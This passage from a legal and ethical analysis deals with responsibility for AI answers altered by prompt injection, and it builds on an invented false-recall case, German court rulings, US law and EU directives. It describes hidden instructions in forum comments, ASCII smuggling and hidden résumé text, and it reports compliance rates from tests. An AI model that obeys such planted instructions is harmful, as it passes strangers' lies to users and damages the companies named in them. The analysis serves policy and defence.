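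Punishing the attempt is harder on the web than in court or at a conference. Courts and conferences know who filed each document, and they can withdraw a privilege that the person wants to keep. Site operators wrote most of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' main sample of web pages, so there is often at least a domain owner to look for. Visitors' comments and fraudulent sites are much harder to trace. Even a known site operator has usually not promised candour to the people whose assistants read the page, although other legal duties may apply.

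Spader treated Elliott's hiding of the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose. That inference is reasonable in court, where anyone can address the judge openly. It is much weaker on the web, where people hide instructions to expose bots or to keep AI companies from using their work. ICML's organisers also hid instructions, to enforce a rule. Penalising every hidden instruction would punish all of these people. A fairer rule would depend on what the instruction was meant to make the model do, and to whom.

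It can be hard to identify who wrote hidden text even when there are few suspects. Auer had only two plausible sources to consider, the authors and the organisers, and at first he blamed the wrong one. A forum page may have many more possible sources, including hundreds of visitors, the site's operator and its advertisers.

None of these penalties fell on a company that makes AI models. Such companies were not parties to the lawsuits and had no agreement with the conferences, so the penalties don't show whether the judges and organisers thought them blameless. Each case also had a named person to hold responsible. When a search page shows a false summary because of an instruction in an anonymous comment, nobody can readily identify the instruction's author, and no person has signed the summary. That leaves only the company that generated the summary and the site that hosted the comment to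 hold responsible.

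## How to divide responsibility among those who could have prevented the harm

In the water-filter story, the visitor who hid the instruction was the most obviously at fault, but the forum, the AI company, the writer and the consumer site could each have stopped the false recall before the public read it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse moral responsibility with a legal duty to pay. A company may owe the public an explanation, a correction or better precautions even if no court would order it to pay.

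### Tests of responsibility

People usually look first for whoever meant to cause the harm, and here that is only the visitor. Intent is a good guide to how harshly to judge someone, but looking only at intent leaves out people who let harm happen through carelessness.

Causal contribution covers more people. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without a person's act or omission. Anyone using this test alone would blame too many people, because the false article would not have existed without the forum, the assistant and the writer. They could also blame too few. If several assistants would have repeated the false recall, each company can say that the writer would have heard it anyway. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this excuse because it would clear every company and leave nobody responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly.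 A particular company decided to pass hidden text to its model, even though no single company controls how much false information is on the web.

Most people would also ask whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm. With AI systems, the knowledge and the control often belong to different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how other businesses will use the models. Those businesses know what they want the model for, but may never hear about the weaknesses.

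Another test is who benefits, on the principle that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the harm it causes others. The AI company earns money from its assistant, and the consumer site saves money on research. Earning money isn't wrong in itself, so benefit is a better reason to make a company pay than to blame it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked who could avoid an accident most cheaply. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed placing the cost of an accident on whichever party was better placed to weigh it against the cost of prevention and act on the result. That party then has an incentive to take precautions that are worth their cost. In an example from Harvard University's *Legal Theory*, someone has no reason to install a safety device, even one whose benefit to society would justify its cost, if a neighbour bears the cost of any injury.

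The economist Mario Rizzo objects that courts can't reliably identify the cheapest avoider while technology keeps changing. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, he prefers a rule that makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Calabresi's test can also be unfair. The filter's manufacturer could cheaply post a notice saying it has recalled nothing, but few people would blame it for a stranger's lie about its product.

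### Many hands and the nearest human

Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum, who applied the idea to computing, stresses answerability, the duty to account for what happened. After a prompt injection, the deployer may be the only party that can give that account, because it may hold the only record of the page as the model received it.

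When many people contribute to an accident, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

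Someone who asks an assistant a question at home is in a similar position to those operators. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers who demonstrated an attack on Gemini's email summaries noted that the victim sees the false summary but never the hidden instruction. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that when users don't know a subject, the system's design should carry more of the burden, for example by making its sources easier to inspect.

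The writer at the consumer site has less of an excuse than the plant's operators, who had misleading instruments and an emergency to deal with. The writer had time to look at the manufacturer's website. It's fair to blame the writer, but blaming only the writer would leave the assistant just as likely to mislead the next person.

### The confused deputy

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translated customers' code into a form the machine could run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write notes for finding errors. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. A customer who had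 no permission to change the billing file gave its name to the compiler, which used its own permission to overwrite the file.

Hardy asks "Who is to blame?" and concludes that the code that wrote the notes was not at fault. It was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and could not keep the two separate. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities", which identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers could then pass on only permissions they already had.

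An assistant that obeys the hidden comment is also a confused deputy, but it gives the visitor credibility instead of access to a file. The writer might have ignored an anonymous forum post, but was more inclined to believe the assistant. Hardy's story also suggests examining the decision to connect the parts. The deployer exposed the writer to the attack by adding retrieval, since a model without web access can't obey a forum comment. The developer could argue, like Tymshare's programmers, that its part worked until someone used it for something new. That argument is weak if the developer sells its model for searching the web, and it fails if the developer runs the assistant itself.

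### What each party could have done

The entries below are judgments about an invented case.

| Party | What it could know | What it could do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction author: the visitor | There had been no recall | Not post the comment | None |
| Host platform: the forum | Visitors can post text that readers can't see | Remove hidden formatting from comments | Low: mostly a one-time change |
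| Model developer | How often the model obeys instructions in outside text | Train the model to resist them and give deployers the test results | High, but spread across everyone who uses the model |
| Deployer: the company running the assistant | How its software prepares pages, and the model's test results if the developer shares them | Change the page format, or require an official notice before reporting a recall | Low to moderate: more computing, slower answers and some delayed warnings |
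| User: the writer | Assistants make mistakes | Open the cited thread and look for a notice from the manufacturer | A few minutes |
| Publisher: the consumer site | Its writers may use assistants | Require confirmation of every recall before publication | A few minutes per article |
| Subject of the claim: the manufacturer | Nothing until the claim spreads | Publish a denial | Low, but too late for the first readers |

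The easiest precaution depends on which harm it is meant to prevent. The consumer site is best placed to prevent harm from the published article, because it needs to check only the recalls it reports. That check works equally well against an injected instruction, a planted claim or the model's own mistake, but it doesn't protect people who ask an assistant the same question at home.

The forum could remove the hidden text with little effort before any assistant read it, but this would address only a small part of the problem. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators write most injected instructions themselves, so they have no reason to remove them. A deployer, however, can protect its users against instructions from every kind of site.

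The deployer can change the page format. Replacing plain text with a rendered snapshot cut the compliance rate from 3.9% to 1.1% in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

One drawback of the snapshot is that the deployer has to load each page in a browser. Snapshots also caused more errors than plain text in the tests. If ordinary pages caused errors as often, the deployer would spoil many harmless answers to prevent a few altered ones. But a deployer whose model accepts longer inputs could probably avoid most of the errors, and any deployer could switch back to plain text when a snapshot fails.

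Whether the change is worth making depends on how much harm it prevents. Let *c* be its cost per question, *r* the share of questions for which the assistant retrieves an injected instruction, *d* the drop in the compliance rate, and *L* the average harm from an altered answer. The change is worth making if:

$$c<r\times d\times L$$

Suppose *r* is 1 in 10,000 and *L* is $100, both invented figures. With *d* at 0.028, the change prevents about $280 of harm per million questions, so it is worth making if it costs less. A false recall that reaches thousands of readers would justify spending much more. But most of the harm falls on users, readers and the manufacturer, so a deployer that counts only its own losses may reject a change that would benefit everyone else.

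### How vendors and their critics divide responsibility

Vendors sometimes treat the problem as the user's. In 2025, the security company FireTail tested chatbots with ASCII smuggling, which hides instructions in invisible characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. Google told FireTail that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such tricks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes this as leaving responsibility with the end user.

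Google has a point, because an attacker can also deceive people with an ordinary false email. But people judge a stranger's email partly by who sent it, and a lie in Gemini's summary seems to come from Gemini. The results for the other chatbots also suggest that Google could have done more. Google does train Gemini to resist injections, so it doesn't leave users to catch all of them.

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article from April 2026, says that vendors almost always dismiss such reports as outside their security programmes. Its author works for a company whose researchers had submitted some of the reports, so this is one side of the dispute. The article proposes dividing responsibility as in cloud computing, where the provider secures the hardware and underlying software, and customers secure their own data, accounts and settings. For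 a chatbot, the vendor would be responsible for the safety of the platform and interface, and the customer for how people use it, what they enter and who has access.

Under this division, the hidden comment seems to be the vendor's responsibility, since the writer neither entered it nor chose to retrieve it. But the proposal covers only vendors and their customers, not the forum, the article's readers, or the filter's manufacturer.

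In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) grades each party's responsibility by how specifically it intended the result and how far it could have foreseen it. He compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The company that chooses the die bears some responsibility for the kinds of result it predictably produces, even though the company doesn't choose how each roll lands. Developers answer for the model's general behaviour, deployers for the setting and safeguards, and users for their requests and for what they do with the output.

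In Hilbert's view, prompt injection can shift responsibility towards "the user or intermediary", but the company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate. Shifting responsibility to the user makes sense for a jailbreak but not for an indirect injection, which the user knows nothing about. Hilbert's layers have no obvious place for a stranger whose text arrives alongside the user's request, so the stranger needs a separate layer.

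Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The business that uses the AI system in its regulated work would remain primarily responsible, and regulators would scrutinize its suppliers more closely. Microsoft helped fund the research, though it is one of the suppliers that would face more scrutiny.

Critics of sharing responsibility worry that it lets powerful companies escape it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, list dispersed responsibility among the harms that AI supply chains cause. They argue that these chains have grown with little planning, which has led to "assumptions of minimal responsibility" that benefit powerful companies and put others at risk. A small consumer site, for example, can't inspect the model behind its assistant and probably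 can't negotiate better safeguards. Thompson similarly warns that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to act.

Sharing blame dilutes it only if there is a fixed amount to divide. The visitor can be fully to blame for the lie while the deployer is also to blame for ignoring an easy precaution. Compensation is different, because whatever one party pays reduces what the others have to pay. Much of the worry about dilution is about compensation, or about duties so vague that each party can leave them to someone else.

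More specific duties would help with the second problem. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. In the water-filter story, the deployer could stop its assistant from using the forum page, and the consumer site could correct its article. Thompson recommends naming in advance who must monitor a system and fix its faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do nothing. He says the overseer should be knowledgeable and independent, but admits this is difficult because the people who know a system best often work for its owner.

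### Who is involved in AI incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, provide some evidence on which companies can prevent harm and what they tell investors about the risks. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents of all kinds in which AI systems had caused harm. They could compare 1,901 of these with reports that a company involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after the incident. They used language models to classify the incidents and filings, and people checked samples of the results.

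Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of these incidents. The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. A few companies clearly have many opportunities to prevent AI harm, but these limitations mean the figure doesn't show that five companies cause three-quarters of it.

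Companies had warned investors in their filings about the relevant type of risk before 58% of the incidents in which they supplied the AI system, compared with 24% of those in which they only deployed it. This fits Reed and colleagues' view that suppliers know more about the risks. But a filing covers only what a company thinks investors would consider important, so a company that gave no warning may still have known about the risk.

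Companies' filings covered 67% of system failures, which include false or misleading output, but none of the 65 incidents that harmed what the researchers call the information ecosystem. The false recall would probably count as misleading output when the writer receives it, and could harm the information ecosystem as it spreads. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that filings rarely mention harms to society because such harms seldom give any one person a claim against the company.

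The pattern was similar for fraud and manipulation, which filings failed to cover in 42% of cases. In most of these cases, a user or outsider had misused the AI system, and the victims bore most of the cost. Prompt injection is also misuse by an outsider, so deployers may have equally little financial reason to prevent it.

### Whether an unknown culprit excuses the company

Even if nobody can find the visitor, the AI company can argue that the visitor alone is to blame. The company didn't write the lie or want anyone to believe it, and the visitor deliberately abused its product. The company can compare itself to the postal service, which people don't blame for delivering a fraudulent letter.

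But a letter arrives in its sender's name, while the assistant gives the visitor's claim as its own answer. The assistant is more like a newspaper that prints an anonymous tip as fact. The newspaper would be at fault even if it never found out who sent the tip.

The company can't plead ignorance either. In Thompson's view, an executive can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they knew that mistakes of that kind were probable. AI companies know this about prompt injection. OpenAI has called it unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Meta warned investors in January 2026 about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents".

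A company's blame for a successful attack depends on what it did about the risk, not just on whether it knew. If knowledge alone were enough, OpenAI's candour would count against it, and a company that avoided studying the problem would look better. If the company used the reasonable precautions available, told users about the remaining risk and quickly corrected the errors it learned of, most of the blame belongs to the visitor. If it skipped an easy precaution that would probably have worked, the visitor's lie doesn't excuse the company, because the precaution was meant to protect users from such lies.

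Even when a careful company is not to blame, someone has to bear the loss. If the visitor can't be found, the loss falls on either the people harmed or the companies that contributed, and the benefit test favours making the companies pay. Hilbert suggests funds like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could help people harmed by altered answers, since it is often impossible to prove what caused the alteration. But if every company paid the same amount regardless of its safeguards, none would have a financial reason to improve them.

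The deployer would have a better excuse if the visitor had planted the false recall as an openly posted claim, because changing the page format would not have removed the claim. The only other precaution, waiting for an official notice, would also delay true warnings. The consumer site would have no better excuse, because a few minutes of checking the manufacturer's website would have exposed either kind of lie.

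## Legal liability of the company that generates the answer

A court can order a company to stop showing a false answer, or to pay for the damage the answer caused. German courts can order a company to stop without finding that it was careless, and in 2026 two of them did so against Google over mistakes by its AI system. No court appears to have ruled yet on an answer altered by an injected instruction, so one can only infer how existing law would apply.

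### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary written by its language model. The overview began with "yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes, and advised readers to be extremely careful. A second search six days later produced a similar text.

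The model had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

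On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I) granted most of the preliminary injunction the two companies had requested. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims. In its judgment, LG München I (2026), the court treated the overview as Google's own statement.

That classification matters because German law distinguishes between direct interferers, who violate someone's rights themselves, and indirect interferers, who contribute to someone else's violation. Conventional search engines are indirect interferers and have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court held that Google was a direct interferer and denied it the protection that European law gives to companies that merely host other people's content.

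The court relied partly on the fact that Google's model had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and that only Google could influence the model's algorithms. But it gave most weight to accusations in the overview that were missing from every linked page. None of those pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies.

Google cited a 2018 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engines did not have to check pages in advance. The federal court reasoned that nobody could make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a search company usually has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich court found that neither reason applied, because people can find their way around the web with links alone, and Google could compare its summary with the linked pages without contacting their authors.

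Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, whatever the article inside adds. The overview was also complete in itself and did not indicate that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

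Finally, the court reasoned that if Google had only a search engine's duties, it would not have to act unless a violation was obvious. The publisher could not sue the linked sites, because they had never made the accusations. Someone harmed by a false statement that took some effort to disprove would then have no one to sue. The court saw this gap as another reason to hold Google directly liable. It did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had already complained.

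Google lost on the most damaging factual claims because it had to prove they were true and could not. But the court refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. That claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

The injunction is provisional. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google planned to appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. No appeal decision has been published.

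### Disagreement among German courts

A regional court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling on 24 September 2026, in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search that gives longer answers. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the model had attributed another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor notified Google twice, but Google declined to act. The court said that if Google had entered the doctor's objections into its own AI, the output would have identified the statements as false.

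That is a fairly easy precaution to take, but it might not work against a planted claim, because the model could check the objection against the same false page and decide that the original answer was right.

Vetrugno lists three other decisions that also support liability. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable under competition law for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. The same month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now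 responsible for the system's output.

This goes too far, because a Berlin court reached the opposite view four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sued over AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheaper imitations of its perfumes. The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises these answers as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write its own content. It also found that the search company does not steer the content, which depends entirely on what other people have published.

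The two cases involved different laws. The Berlin claim was for trademark infringement, which requires the defendant to have used the trademark in its own commercial communication. The perfume company also said it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. But both courts considered whether an ordinary user would take the answer as a statement by the company that generated it, and they disagreed. Until a higher court settles the point, a company in Google's position can cite the Berlin decision.

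### Applying the Munich ruling to an injected answer

Suppose the assistant in the water-filter story is a search feature like AI Overviews, and the filter's manufacturer sues the assistant's deployer in Munich over the false recall claim. The outcome could depend on whether the forum visitor hid an instruction or simply posted the claim.

| Munich court's reason | Hidden instruction to report a recall | Recall claimed openly in a comment |
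|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the model's own words | Applies, unless the instruction dictated the wording | Applies, unless the answer quotes the comment |
| The linked pages don't contain the claim | Applies to the page as a reader sees it, but not to its code | Does not apply |
| The company could have checked the answer against the pages | Applies if the check uses only visible text | A check would seem to confirm the claim |
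| The victim has nobody else to sue | Does not apply if someone can identify the visitor | Does not apply if someone can identify the visitor |

The deployer could argue that it only repeated the page, because the hidden comment did mention a recall. That argument is weak if the judges look at the page as an ordinary user would, because someone who followed the link would find a thread about water filters with no visible mention of a recall. Similarly, anyone who followed Google's first link found an article about a different company.

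The Munich court also dealt with claims that might have had a source. Google had submitted customer reviews that complained of poor service and of paid subscriptions the publisher had not delivered. The court held that Google had made such claims its own by rewording them, and that reviews by unknown people did not prove them true. This part of the ruling is closest to prompt injection, because a forum visitor is also an unknown person whose text the model turns into an answer. It suggests that the manufacturer could get an injunction in either version of the story.

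The deployer's better argument is that it didn't have sole control over the output. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because nobody else could influence its algorithms, but an injection lets an outsider influence the output. The court's concern about a gap in protection is also weaker here, since the visitor made the false statement and would be liable if they could be found. Neither point is likely to prevent an injunction, because an injunction doesn't require fault and the deployer chose to let its model read text that users can't see.

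Under German law, the manufacturer could generally recover damages for this kind of harm only if the deployer had acted intentionally or negligently, so the court would have to decide whether the deployer had taken reasonable precautions against injection. An injunction would not affect the article that the consumer site had already published. It would not help the writer either, because personality rights protect the people and companies a false statement is about, not the people who believe it.

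### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services broad immunity. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so a forum is generally not liable for its visitors' comments. But a service is itself a content provider if it is responsible, even in part, for the "creation or development" of the information. This means two parties can both be content providers for the same text.

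Courts interpreted that phrase long before chatbots. Villanueva discusses a case against Roommates.com, a flatmate-finding site that required users to answer discriminatory questions. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop the unlawful parts of users' profiles and was not immune for them. It remained immune for what users wrote in an open text box. A service can therefore lose its immunity for one part of a page and keep it for another.

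*Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022) involved a product closer to an AI summary. The company collected public records and sold reports on people, and the plaintiffs alleged that its summaries of criminal charges were inaccurate. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the company from claims that its own processing had produced the inaccuracies.

Villanueva applies these cases to Grok's public replies on X. If Grok only restates a question or shows news reports, X can argue that Grok is a neutral tool, like the recommendation features that courts have protected. That argument is weaker when Grok gives its own verdict and X encourages users to rely on it. Villanueva notes that no court has set a clear rule for this situation.

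An injected answer would be a harder case than a hallucination. The alleged errors in *Henderson* arose in the company's own processing, whereas in the water-filter story the visitor wrote the false claim and the model passed it on. The wording of Section 230 fits either side's argument. The deployer could argue that everything defamatory in the answer came from another content provider. The manufacturer could reply that the visitor provided only invisible text, and that the assistant turned it into a public statement and presented it as a finding.

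The deployer's position would be strongest if its assistant quoted an openly posted comment and named the forum as the source. It would be weakest if the visitor had only told the assistant to leave out good reviews of a competing filter, because the model alone would then have developed the misleading summary.

An instruction to omit something could be the hardest kind for a company to excuse under Section 230. But it might still be difficult to sue over, because a summary that contains only true statements may not be defamatory.

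Villanueva suggests that consumer protection law may fit better than publishers' liability. The Federal Trade Commission can act against products that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important, even if no single sentence is false. In 2025, it challenged a company's claims about the accuracy of its AI detection tool because the company allegedly lacked evidence for them. A deployer that advertised reliable answers while knowing that its assistant often followed instructions in strangers' web pages could face a similar complaint. This approach addresses the harm to users, which defamation law does not, but it depends on the agency's willingness to act.

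### Defamation suits against AI companies

A company that loses its immunity is not automatically liable. In the United States, a person suing for defamation must normally show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. The court found that, in these circumstances, a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, and the journalist soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

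The court also found no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and Walters had not shown what a careful company would have done differently. He also had not shown that the output harmed him or that OpenAI knew it was false.

The Georgia and Munich courts seem to disagree about warnings because they were considering different readers. In the Georgia case, the reader was one sceptical journalist who knew ChatGPT's limits. The Munich court had to consider everyone who might see a search page, and the text on that page carried no warning. The writer in the water-filter story believed the answer and published it, so a deployer would find it harder to rely on *Walters* in that case.

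The negligence finding would also be easier to challenge after an injection. Walters could not identify a specific precaution that OpenAI had neglected, but the filter's manufacturer could name one, such as changing the format in which the model receives web pages. That change reduced compliance with injected instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' tests. The deployer might reply that its existing safeguards worked better.

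Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company can't avoid liability for negligence by calling its AI system unpredictable. The courts they cite require a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On that view, it wouldn't matter that the deployer had never heard of the forum. Their argument mainly concerns agents that take harmful actions, and they promote a legal registration system for such agents, but the principle comes from ordinary negligence cases.

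In a related case now before a California court, the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit followed alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, so a ruling might clarify what safeguards a developer owes the public without addressing false answers.

Two defamation suits against Google are closer to the Munich facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. In October 2025, the activist Robby Starbuck sued because several of Google's models had falsely accused him of serious crimes. He alleges that Google kept producing such statements after he complained. If he proves this, Google would find it harder to deny that it knew of the problem. By the end of 2025,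 neither case had produced a ruling on fault or on the effect of disclaimers.

A person who relies on an answer may have a claim too, at least against a business they are dealing with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason the customer should have had to check one page against another. The decision came from a small-claims body and concerned a company's statements about its own fares. It would be much less applicable to a general search assistant that misinforms someone about another company's water filter.

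### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim for some injuries caused by software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even if people use it over the internet, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without having been careless. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so they could claim against both the model developer and the deployer.

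Assistants already on the market remain under the 1985 rules. But under the Directive's preamble, a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release, so a major change of model could bring an existing assistant under the new rules.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Reading untrusted web pages is the intended use of a search assistant. A deployer could still argue that no company can block every injection, and that people aren't entitled to expect perfect resistance.

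A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This probably wouldn't help an AI company, because researchers have described indirect prompt injection publicly since 2023, and the defence doesn't cover known defects that are hard to fix.

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the Directive also does not reduce the company's liability to the injured person. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. This rule is clearer than anything in the German or American cases, and it would apply even if nobody ever identified the person who hid the instruction.

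But most victims of an altered answer could not use the Directive, because it covers only certain kinds of damage:

| Loss caused by an altered answer | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Someone follows false medical advice and becomes ill | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Someone suffers medically recognised psychological harm | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| False instructions lead someone to damage their own home | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
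| A manufacturer loses sales after a false recall | No |
| A person or company loses its good name | No |
| A reader wastes money on a worse product | No |

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which is another reason the filter's manufacturer could not. Its third-party rule is therefore most useful for physical injury, while loss of reputation falls under laws like the one the Munich court applied.

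Even an injured person would face the objection that information is not a product, as the preamble states. The EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in a 2021 case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product.

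An AI company could compare its assistant's answer to that article. The injured person could reply that the defect lay in the software, which followed a stranger's instruction, and that the wrong advice was only the result. This reply works better for an injected instruction than for a planted claim, where the software may have accurately summarised a false page, as its designers intended. No court has had the chance to decide the point under the new Directive.

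### The AI Act's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses, which describes prompt injection quite closely. The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that filters job applications and software that helps judges research facts and law. It could therefore cover a hidden instruction in a job candidate's web page or a court filing. An ordinary assistant that answers questions about water filters is not classed as high-risk.

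The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would make little difference to general search assistants, because the duty wouldn't cover them on either date.

The Act also does not give victims a direct claim for compensation. The Munich court held that the Act did not apply to the publisher's case because it provided only for a complaint to a supervisory authority, alongside any remedies under other laws. Once Article 15 applies, however, a breach could support a claim under the Product Liability Directive. A court must presume that a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. Someone injured because a high-risk system followed an injected instruction might then need to prove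 only that the system lacked the required protection and that this caused the injury.

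## Legal duties of the instruction's author, the host platform, the publisher and the user

Besides the company that generates an altered answer, a victim might sue the person who planted the instruction, the site that carried it, the publisher that repeated the answer and, in principle, the user. Most of the law that applies to these other parties is older than language models and assumes that one person deceives another directly.

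### The instruction author

Fraud generally requires a false statement, made to deceive, that the victim relies on and loses money by. Someone who hides an instruction from human readers has not yet lied to a person, but people can commit fraud by telling a lie they expect someone else to pass on, and a court could treat an assistant as the go-between. The case against the operators of the fake DeBank site would be fairly strong, since they wanted agents to vouch for it to users with cryptocurrency to lose. The case would be weaker against a prankster who makes a chatbot mention cows, because the prankster isn't trying to get anyone's money.

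A planted claim can be an ordinary lie, unlike an instruction to rank a product first, which is neither true nor false. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, by the lawyers Bush and Gray, cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text aimed at hiring software. More than 90% of that text was invented skills, jobs and qualifications rather than instructions. An employer who finds an invented degree can treat it like any other lie on an application, even if it was hidden from human readers.

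Defamation requires communicating a damaging falsehood to a third person. Nobody reads the hidden comment in the water-filter story, so the comment alone probably doesn't count. But the assistant's answer does reach a person, and in American law someone who makes a statement is generally also liable for repetition that they intended or could reasonably expect. The visitor wrote the comment so that assistants would repeat it.

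Computer misuse law is a poor fit for indirect prompt injection, at least in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who enter a computer system, or part of one, without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this test to asking whether a gate was up or down for the defendant. Khanna explains in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that someone who plants an instruction never passes through a gate. They write where they are allowed to, and the assistant fetches the text with its user's permission.

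Another part of the Act covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer. A prosecutor would have to show that the instruction's author caused the transmission even though the assistant chose which page to read. The prosecutor would also have to argue that a false sentence in an answer counts as damage, which the Act defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

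Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell University, cites no prosecution for planting such text. Khanna proposes extending the Act to anyone who makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. That would close the gap, but it could also criminalise a blogger for hiding a notice that tells AI systems to write a poem about corn.

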